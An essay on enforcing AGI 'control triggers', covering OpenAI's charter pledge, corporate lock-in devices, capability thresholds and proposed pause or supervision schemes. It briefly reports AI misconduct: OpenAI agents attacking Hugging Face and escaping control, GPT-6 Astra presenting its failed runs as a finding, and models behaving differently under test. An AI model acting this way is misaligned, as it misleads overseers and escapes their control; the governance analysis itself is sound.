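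*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, the day before the new Microsoft terms, set out how OpenAI would now pursue its mission. It omits the charter's pledge to step aside for a safer project. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, the new principles do not formally repeal the charter, and Willison's history, published a day later, describes the charter's text as unchanged since at least March 2019. Because the pledge remains in the charter but is absent from the newer document, a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

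In place of the old pledge, Altman said he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the pledge did, since it could apply even when OpenAI is ahead. But it is much weaker because it is a prediction, with no stated condition and no promise to stop competing.

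There is a reasonable case for dropping the original pledge to join forces with the leading project. Altman warns in his new principles against leaving superintelligence under the control of a small handful of companies, and the pledge could concentrate power further. It might also speed up a project that ought to slow down. But Altman gave no reason for leaving out the best-known commitment in the old principles, even though he promised in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

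## Who can enforce a trigger when both parties want it gone

Two companies can end a contract between them whenever both want to. OpenAI and Microsoft could both gain by dropping the AGI clause, even if the public lost more than the companies gained. To stop such a deal, someone who does not share in the gains needs either a say over the change or standing to challenge it in court.

A public-benefit lock-in is a legal device meant to stop a company's later owners from dropping its public purpose. The main devices differ in who must consent to a change and who may sue over it. Suppose Dunmore's revenue has reached $9.9 billion, and its directors and investors have agreed to cancel the trust's right to three board seats. Whether they can do so depends on which device the founders chose years earlier.

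### Benefit corporations

If the founders had relied only on making Dunmore a public benefit corporation, the deal would probably go through, because the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit is weak. A town that depended on Dunmore's reactors could not sue, since under the Delaware statute directors owe no duty to people whose only claim is an interest in the public benefit.

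Stockholders could sue, but only if they hold at least 2 percent of the company, which would cost about $17 billion at OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If the company lists on a stock market, a group with $2 million of stock could sue. In this respect, listing would help protect the company's mission, though people usually think of it as a threat.

Leaving PBC status has also become easier. When Delaware created the form in 2013, a company needed the votes of two thirds of its shares to drop it. In 2020 the legislature removed that requirement and a similar one for adopting the form, so an ordinary majority is now enough for either. The change made the form more attractive to companies with many shareholders, but founders who had relied on the two-thirds rule without copying it into their own certificate would have lost its protection.

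A certificate of incorporation can impose duties on directors beyond those in the statute. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that directors of the public benefit corporation OpenAI was planning would have no primary duty to its charitable mission unless the certificate gave them one. The certificate now does so for safety and security decisions, but on other matters, such as lobbying, the directors may still weigh the mission against profit.

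### Purpose trusts and Patagonia

Dunmore's purpose trust would be a bigger obstacle if it already held its special shares, because the directors and investors would need its consent. The trustees might consent because they have come to like the directors, or because they believe a friendly compromise will serve the public better than a fight. The enforcer could then take the trustees to court for giving away the rights the trust exists to hold. But the founders also chose the enforcer, and if that person favours the deal too, there may be nobody left to object.

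Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, avoided part of this problem by having no outside investors. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave away the company, then worth about $3 billion. The voting stock, 2 percent of the total, went to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 percent went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its dividends on environmental causes, so nobody at Patagonia can get rich by persuading the trust to give up its votes.

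The Chouinard family still guides the trust and chooses its leaders, so the arrangement depends on the family and its successors continuing to care about the environment. Few AI developers could copy it. The Chouinards could give Patagonia away because they owned all of it, whereas a developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for computing power has to sell shares to people who expect a return.

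Anthropic and the long-standing stockholders who can enforce its trust agreement have good reason to sue trustees who abuse their power, but much less reason to sue trustees who give it up.

### Steward-ownership

Under steward-ownership, the people who hold a company's votes can neither sell them for a gain nor pay the company's profits to themselves. In a version common in Germany, an outside foundation holds a share with about 1 percent of the votes and a veto over any sale of the company or change to these rules. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted the model in 2018. Its two owners permanently gave up the right to sell the company or take money out of it, and gave the veto to the Purpose Foundation.

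The foundation has no say in daily business, so it rarely has reason to quarrel with the managers, and it gains nothing from a sale. It also holds vetoes at other companies, and founders elsewhere would stop trusting it if it let one company out of its commitment. Dunmore's trustees look after a single company, so they don't have this reason to refuse.

A veto over sales would not stop Dunmore from giving a buyer an exclusive licence to its reactor designs, because no shares would change hands. Microsoft got its rights to OpenAI's post-AGI models through a licence, so a steward-ownership veto limited to sales would not have stopped the change.

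### The British asset lock

A British law of 2004 created the community interest company (CIC), a form for businesses that serve a community, and put a lock on its assets. A CIC may not transfer its assets for less than their full market value, except to another body with a similar lock or for the benefit of the community. If it closes, it pays its creditors and returns the shareholders' original capital, and anything left goes to another body with such a lock. The shareholders cannot vote to remove the lock. They can dissolve the company or turn it into a charity, but they cannot turn it into an ordinary company.

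A public regulator can investigate a community interest company (CIC), remove its directors and bring a case in the company's name. The regulator may use its supervisory powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs, so in practice it does not intervene in most of them.

The lock is hard to undo, but it protects the value of the assets more than control over them. As a CIC, Dunmore could sell its reactor designs to anyone who paid the full price, and the lock would then apply to the proceeds instead of the designs. A CIC can also pay private shareholders no more than 35 percent of its distributable profits in total. This cap suits a village shop or a local bus service better than a company that has to raise billions for an uncertain technology.

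### The attorneys general

An American charity has no owners who could agree to divide up its assets, and a state official protects its purpose on the public's behalf. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice notes that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state, even when the charity is incorporated elsewhere.

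Both officials used these powers when OpenAI planned its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to analyse the deal. OpenAI had proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. Neither official went to court, and both agreed not to object in return for conditions.

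Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The attorneys general had unusual leverage because a lawsuit could have delayed a deal that $22.5 billion from SoftBank depended on. They lost that leverage once OpenAI completed the restructuring.

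They did not save the part of the old arrangement closest to a control trigger, OpenAI's promise that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." According to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit now has no right to govern AGI beyond its powers over safety decisions and the company's board. The campaign accepted that such a right would have been a large concession, because it would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes for a stock market listing.

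### What the attorneys general can still enforce

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the nonprofit to give the state 21 days' notice before it surrenders its special voting rights, and also before a sale of control or a change to the company's mission. The 21 days begin only when the notice includes all the material facts, and the nonprofit must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to study them. Senior people at the company must also be available for quarterly meetings. If the two sides disagree, a San Francisco court decides.

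A right to notice is weaker than a right to consent. If the nonprofit's directors decided to give up their control of the company, Bonta would have three weeks to change their minds or ask a judge to intervene. He would probably have to argue that the directors were breaching their duties to the mission, and they would reply that they had used their judgment.

An attorney general's power over those directors goes beyond the listed terms. Not For Private Gain argues that an attorney general could in principle intervene if those directors kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee failed to halt a dangerous model for commercial reasons. As a condition, Delaware also required the company to use the principles in OpenAI's charter, which includes the pledge to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. This gives Jennings grounds to ask what happened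 to the pledge, but the pledge would bind the company more firmly if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

Another weak point in the nonprofit's control is that, although only it can appoint the company's directors, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 percent of the stock when the deal closed, so about 90 percent of the other shares would have had to vote for removal. If new share issues cut its stake to 15 percent, 78 percent of the others would be enough. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements, but they would know that shareholders had removed their predecessors.

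A year after the agreement, *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics, found that the nonprofit had met the minimum requirement for separate directors. Two of its 11 directors did not also sit on the company's board, and the second, Paul Christiano, had joined about six weeks before the deadline. An attorney general can easily check the number of separate directors, but proving that the other nine put the mission first would be much harder.

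Attorneys general also answer to voters in one state, although this charity's beneficiaries live all over the world. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the company's concessions. The memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. An official may worry that a large employer will leave the state if pushed too hard. The two parties can also end the memorandum by written consent, so a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to cancel it.

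In 2026, both officials showed that they were willing to confront the company. In July, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California served a subpoena in September. Delaware then opened its own investigation, a year after letting the restructuring through (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November, California sued both the nonprofit and the company.

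The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Its claims rest on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which also apply to companies that no charity has ever controlled. A court could impose penalties or order OpenAI to change its conduct, but neither would transfer control of the technology. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is right, the Attorney General may not learn much from the quarterly meetings either.

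Members of the public can ask an attorney general or a regulator to act, but the official decides whether to do so. In April 2025 a coalition of about 60 groups petitioned Bonta to go to court over the restructuring, which obliged him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). He negotiated instead. The coalition later asked him to have the nonprofit's assets independently valued and to check whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments, the Economic Security Project reports. By July 2026 two coalition members were calling on the federal securities regulator to get involved (Aguilar and Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026).

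### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself. He argued that his donations came with terms requiring OpenAI to make its work open source and remain a nonprofit. His claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman included breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment. He also accused Microsoft of aiding a breach of duty. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

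Elon Musk's right to bring the case was in doubt from the start. If his donations had created a charitable trust, he could ask a court to enforce it, but if they were ordinary gifts, he had no standing to challenge what OpenAI did with them (Fortune, 2025). In early 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to block the restructuring while the case continued. She indicated that she would have been inclined to block it if the trust had been clearly established.

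OpenAI (2025) then asked her to reject the charitable trust claim without a trial, arguing in part that Musk lacked standing. She refused in January 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she found the evidence unclear but ruled that Musk had not lost his standing by donating through an intermediary.

The trial ended on 18 May, after three weeks of testimony. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, so he was too late to bring a charitable trust claim over anything he knew or should have known about before August 2021. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed his claims.

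So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust. The jurors also did not decide the claim against Microsoft, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. Musk said he would appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal might be hard to win, according to Fortune (2026).

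The case offers a little hope to outsiders who want to enforce a company's mission. A donor who could plausibly claim to have attached conditions to a gift got as far as a trial, and the lawsuit made public the contract that contained the AGI clause. But most of the people AGI would affect have never given OpenAI anything. Those who can afford such a lawsuit may also have other reasons to bring it. Musk owned a competing AI company, and winning would have weakened its rival.

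The time limit for suing is a particular problem when a company weakens a commitment gradually. Suppose Dunmore starts loosening its trigger in 2030 and abolishes it in 2036. A plaintiff who sues in 2031 can show very little harm, but one who waits until 2036 will face the argument that the claim is too late because the problem was obvious years earlier. A court might treat each change as a separate breach with its own deadline, but plaintiffs couldn't count on that.

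### Which devices are hardest to undo

The table puts the devices in order, from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Device | Who must consent to undo it | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|
| Contract between two companies | Both companies | Usually only those companies |
| Delaware public benefit corporation | The board and a majority of the voting stock | Stockholders with a large enough stake |
| Charity that controls a company, as at OpenAI | The charity's board, after notice to California | The attorneys general, and perhaps a donor who attached conditions |
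| Purpose trust that holds the votes | Whoever the trust's documents name | The enforcer, or others the documents name |
| Veto share held by an outside foundation | The owners and the foundation | The foundation |
| Community interest company | No private party can remove the lock; Parliament would have to change the law | The regulator |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A purpose trust's strength depends on its documents, and one that investors can override may be easier to undo than a charity supervised by an active attorney general. A charity's money is also better protected than its control over a company. OpenAI's nonprofit could not simply hand its $130 billion stake to Microsoft, but its board may give up the shares that let it choose the company's directors.

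The two strongest devices take the decision away from everyone who would profit from changing the trigger. They are also the least tested at the scale of an AI developer and the least popular with investors.

### The cost of permanence

Dunmore's founders could try to write a rule that nobody could change, but they might have chosen the wrong threshold or the wrong holder. Suppose a well-designed trigger would bring the public $50 billion and a badly designed one would cost it $30 billion. Suppose also that insiders who can amend the trigger would always cancel a bad one, but would also cancel a good one half the time to keep control. A permanent rule is then better for the public if the chance of a bad design is below about 45 percent. If the insiders would cancel a good trigger only a tenth of the time, the permanent rule is better only if that chance is below about 14 percent.

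A permanent trigger is therefore most useful when insiders have the strongest reasons to cheat, such as when a company is about to become enormously valuable. But a trigger for AI also has a high chance of being badly designed. The preset capability levels in Anthropic's safety policy lasted less than two and a half years, and a trigger written in 2026 might have to last much longer than that before it fires.

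Charities have long had this problem. Beryl Buck, a widow who died in 1975, left about $10 million in oil stock to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, California. A takeover of the oil company multiplied the value of the gift, and by the mid-1980s several hundred million dollars was reserved for one of the richest counties in the United States. The trustee, the San Francisco Foundation, asked a court to let it use some of the money in poorer counties nearby, but the court refused in 1986. Nearly forty years later, the foundation helped lead the petition to hold OpenAI to its original purpose.

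American courts can change a charitable trust whose purpose has become impossible or impractical to carry out, but spending the money in Marin was neither impossible nor impractical. This strict standard blocked a sensible plan there and would also have blocked a selfish one. A judge with more freedom to approve good changes would need a way to recognise them, and in a dispute over an AI trigger, most of the expert witnesses might work for the companies that wanted it removed.

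## Whether the crossing of a threshold can be measured in AI

Even a trigger that nobody can amend does nothing until somebody establishes that the company has crossed the threshold. Insurers have faced this problem with catastrophe bonds. An insurer sells the bond to investors and keeps some or all of their money if a specified disaster strikes before the bond expires. Otherwise, the investors get their money back. Hundreds of millions of dollars can depend on whether a particular storm meets the bond's terms.

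### What insurers learned from catastrophe bonds

The obvious trigger for a catastrophe bond is the sponsor's own losses, since those are what it wants to cover. But investors can't see inside the sponsor's insurance portfolio, as Wharton's *Cat Bond Primer* (2021) explains, so they find it hard to check the figure. A sponsor spending the bondholders' money may also settle claims carelessly. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* describes a five-year legal fight between a reinsurer and its bondholders over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane.

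Some bonds therefore use a physical reading, such as the wind speed at a named location. Neither side controls the wind, and anyone can look up the reading. Artemis, a trade publication, says that such a trigger can produce an answer within days, while one based on actual losses may take months or years.

A trigger based on a measurement carries basis risk, the chance that the reading doesn't match the harm. Suppose a $100 million bond pays out if the wind at a coastal station passes 130 miles an hour. If a storm with winds of 120 stalls over the city, floods it and costs the insurer $300 million, the bond pays nothing. The bond pays in full if a storm with winds above 130 at the station crosses an empty stretch of coast and costs the insurer $5 million.

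Reuters describes a move towards observable triggers in catastrophe bonds, but the OECD calls the older, loss-based triggers the most common type. *Prevalence of different catastrophe bond trigger mechanisms changes from year to year* (AIR Worldwide, 2014) noted that sponsors were then in a strong position to set terms, and that many chose loss-based triggers to avoid basis risk, the risk that the payout won't match the loss. The side that suffers the harm wants a trigger that tracks it, while the side that pays wants a number nobody can dispute. With AI, the public would suffer much of the harm, but it usually has no part in the negotiation.

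Financial Protection Forum's *Parametric Insurance for Disaster Response* lists what a good reading needs. It should be objective, a third party should be able to verify it, it should correlate with the losses, and neither party should be able to influence it. No measure of AI meets all four conditions. The main candidates fail in different ways:

| Threshold | How early it fires | How clear it is | How honest it is likely to be |
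|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the model exists | Clear, given full records | The developer keeps the records |
| Revenue or profit | After the product sells | Clear | Auditors check it |
| Benchmark score | Often early, but unpredictably | Exact, but depends on the set-up | Developers can train for the test |
| AI's share of AI research | Possibly late | Poor | The developer holds most of the evidence |
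| Expert panel | When the experts get access | Depends on the standard of proof | Depends on who appoints and informs them |

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. State laws in California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Crossing these thresholds brings legal duties and doesn't transfer control, but a control trigger could use the same measure. Its great advantage is that developers plan their computing power in advance, so they know before building a model that it will cross the threshold.

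But compute is an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an illustration in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year. At that rate of efficiency gain, a model that needed 10^26 operations this year would need a ninth as many in two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25. It would be just as capable but fall far below the American threshold. A legislature can lower the threshold, but the parties to a private contract would have to renegotiate theirs, and one of them would probably prefer to keep it unchanged.

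Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 17.5 percent on the standard test at a low reasoning setting and 62.7 percent at the highest, though its training compute was the same both times.

### Revenue and profit

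New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors already check revenue, just as they check the figures behind loan covenants.

AI companies can cross a revenue threshold very quickly. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company with $50 million in revenue would reach a $500 million threshold in one year at Anthropic's pace, and in about 22 months if it grew 3.5-fold a year. At tenfold growth, raising the threshold to $1 billion would delay the crossing by less than four months, so negotiating the exact number for weeks would be a waste of time.

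A bigger problem is that revenue depends on what a company sells. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that developers have internal models stronger than the ones they release. A dangerous model used only for a laboratory's own research might never push the laboratory's revenue over a threshold. Profit would come later still, since developers spend so heavily on computing power. The profit test in OpenAI's AGI clause had this defect. A profit threshold suits the Windfall Clause, which is meant to share wealth, but it is a poor way to detect danger.

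### Benchmark scores

FrontierMath is a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier was released in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then solved 13 percent, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. A trigger set at 90 percent in July 2025 would therefore have been reached within 14 months, even if the people who set it had expected it to last a decade.

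According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI issued a second version of the test in June 2026, with 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 48. A contract would have to specify which version counted. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and held 28 of the original 48 problems with their solutions. That doesn't seem to have helped it, since GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, though the difference was not statistically significant. Still, few investors would sign a contract that depended on a test if the other party held most of the solutions.

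Other results for GPT-6 Astra show how much a score can depend on the test's details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen old flaws in training, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39 percent. On ARC-AGI-3, the highest score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent when ARC Prize let the model use OpenAI's system for preserving its reasoning between steps. On either test, a trigger set at 80 percent would have fired under one set-up but not the other.

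Even a near-perfect score did not settle whether AGI had arrived. Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human, called the result a milestone but not AGI. Two months later, Mollick (2026) judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, using a definition that covers only intellectual work at a computer.

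Combining many tests into an index makes it harder to game but hides differences between skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. Astra led in mathematics by enough to set a record, but trailed Fable on software, by 164 to 167. Scores can also change without any change to the model. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166, presumably because Epoch AI had added results. That revision would have carried Fable past a threshold of 165.

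A model's score on an index also does not reliably predict its performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on the real tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

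A score of 65 percent does not mean that a model can do 65 percent of the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment from an earlier round of the same tests in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. Hong and colleagues also removed a chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing such tasks is sensible in a test meant to find what AI still can't do, but it would be a serious flaw in a contract, because each newly automated task would leave the test and hold the score down.

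### The share of AI research done by AI

A threshold based on AI's contribution to AI research would come closer to what worries many people, because models that speed up the building of better models could leave everyone else little time to react. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers one possible measure, the share of research tasks given to OpenAI's agents that they complete unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, that share rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to an estimated 46 percent in October.

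That average covers very different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. If a laboratory gave its agents only those two kinds of task, the overall success rate would be about 47 percent when 40 percent of the tasks were checks, and 52 percent when half were. The laboratory could cross a 50 percent threshold, or stay under it, by changing what it asked the agents to do.

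Short tasks may also be the wrong thing to count. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and choosing a research direction is not one of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

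Anthropic's policy instead uses the pace of progress. Its research threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles, so that one year brings what would have taken two, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's illustration, the combined gain from computing power and algorithms is normally ninefold a year and would have to reach 81-fold.

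This is a demanding test. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why with a simple model in which new algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If computing power stays the same, labour has to become four times as productive to double the rate of algorithmic discovery. Doubling overall progress takes an even larger increase, because better algorithms are only one source of progress. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers would need a tenfold speed-up. AI could therefore transform how a laboratory works well before the threshold is crossed.

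The test also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

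In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic had written in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

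### Who gains from an early or a late finding

Incumbents usually want to delay a finding that would transfer control away from them, while the recipient wants it early, but contract terms can reverse these preferences. Until April 2026, for example, a verified finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. Reuters also cited a report that a large investment from Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI listed its shares or achieved AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI". Microsoft's Satya Nadella preferred to wait until the world economy was growing by 10 percent a year before recognizing AGI. Both men may have been sincere, but their positions also suited their companies.

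A company's warnings also depend on their audience. A listed company that plays down a risk may face lawsuits from its shareholders, so it has reason to warn early in its prospectus. This could partly explain why Anthropic gave a stronger warning in its early November filing than in its August report, although its models had also improved in between.

A developer can more easily admit that its model has crossed a threshold when the consequences for the developer are small. OpenAI announced at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The company added safeguards and limited what the public version would do, but it kept control of the model, and the announcement also advertised the model's capabilities. OpenAI might have been slower to reach the same finding if that had required handing its board to someone else. Models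 may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so even a developer that wants an accurate result can get a wrong one.

### How developers moved their own thresholds

Developers have revised capability thresholds as their models approached them. In March 2025, Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the relevant threshold or the required safeguards were in place.

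The February 2026 rewrite of the policy ended the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as "a binary trigger" and quotes an executive who saw no sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". By July the policy's main table no longer included the entry-level threshold, only the much higher one of replacing the whole research staff or doubling the pace. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, and says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

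When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

A critic will see companies changing the standard just before they had to meet it. The companies can answer that they wrote the first thresholds with little idea what the models would be like, and that a bad threshold is worth replacing. Anthropic had also warned from the start, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out, that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. I find the companies' answer partly convincing because the old levels were vague, but the stated reasons also included competition, which has nothing to do with measurement.

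That leaves the charge of convenience partly unanswered.

### The case for expert judgment

If every number can mislead, the parties could ask experts to weigh all the evidence. For example, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, it found that a staff survey offered little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported that conclusion. A rule based on the survey would have given the right answer from weak evidence, and might have failed with the next model.

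Expert judgment can also provide a clear trigger. When one drug company buys another, part of the price often depends on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a treatment by a certain date. The agency has to use a great deal of judgment to weigh safety and benefit, but the companies only have to check whether it approved the treatment in time. This works because the agency exists independently of the contract and makes its decisions for reasons unrelated to it. AI has no equivalent body whose decision both sides would accept.

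Sceptics reply that experts would often disagree about the cases that matter most. Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls in the middle of METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so whether it has been crossed depends on the standard of proof. Suppose the range keeps its proportions as progress speeds up. A panel that had to act as soon as it could not rule out a doubling would act at a central estimate of about 1.3. A panel that needed the whole range to lie above 2 would wait until the central estimate reached about 3.1. A contract that appoints a panel therefore leaves much of the threshold undefined unless it also states how sure the panel must be.

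Expert assessments can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later, which is a long delay in a field where progress may be doubling.

Finally, experts depend on what the company shows them. Anthropic gave METR internal data and interviews with staff, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore saw METR's conclusion without most of the reasons for it. Anthropic had agreed to this review when no board seats depended on the result, and a company about to lose control would have much less reason to share internal information.

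## How to design a trigger for advanced AI

Most published designs for AI would transfer a single power at the threshold, usually the power to stop a training run or a release, and would leave the developer's board in place. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full design. It proposes placing a team of supervisors inside each leading developer, with the same access as employees. A supervisor who does not report to the chief executive could stop a training run above a stated amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated capability level, and the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). All the participating developers would pay into one fund for the supervisors, so none would pay its own. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

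*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines an earlier scheme by the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under this scheme, when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and similar models. Other developers pause similar work once they hear of the result, and everyone resumes only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

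Developers have made their own proposals. In June 2026, Anthropic published a framework that starts with thresholds in training compute and would eventually replace them with capability thresholds. Evaluators would be assigned so that developers could not choose lenient ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei wrote that month that releases should be "blocked or reversed" if models missed high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier,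 Part 2* (2026) also proposed speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

| Proposal | Threshold | Verifier | Holder | Amendment rule | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Limits on compute and capability; agents leaving a sandbox | Supervisors inside the developer | A supervisor who can order a stop | The parties to the contract, until a law replaces it | The limits themselves, and the evidence a stop requires |
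| Coordinated pausing | A failed test for dangerous capabilities | The developer, a third party or a shared auditor | Nobody | The developers, or legislators if it becomes law | What a formal agreement would contain |
| Anthropic's June framework | Training compute, later capability | An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer | The government, if it can block releases | A review of the criteria at least once a year | When capability replaces compute |
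| Amodei's November outline | Limits on the speed of self-improvement | Evaluators working inside the developer | The government, over risky training | Legislators | Much of the detail, in what Amodei calls "an early outline" |
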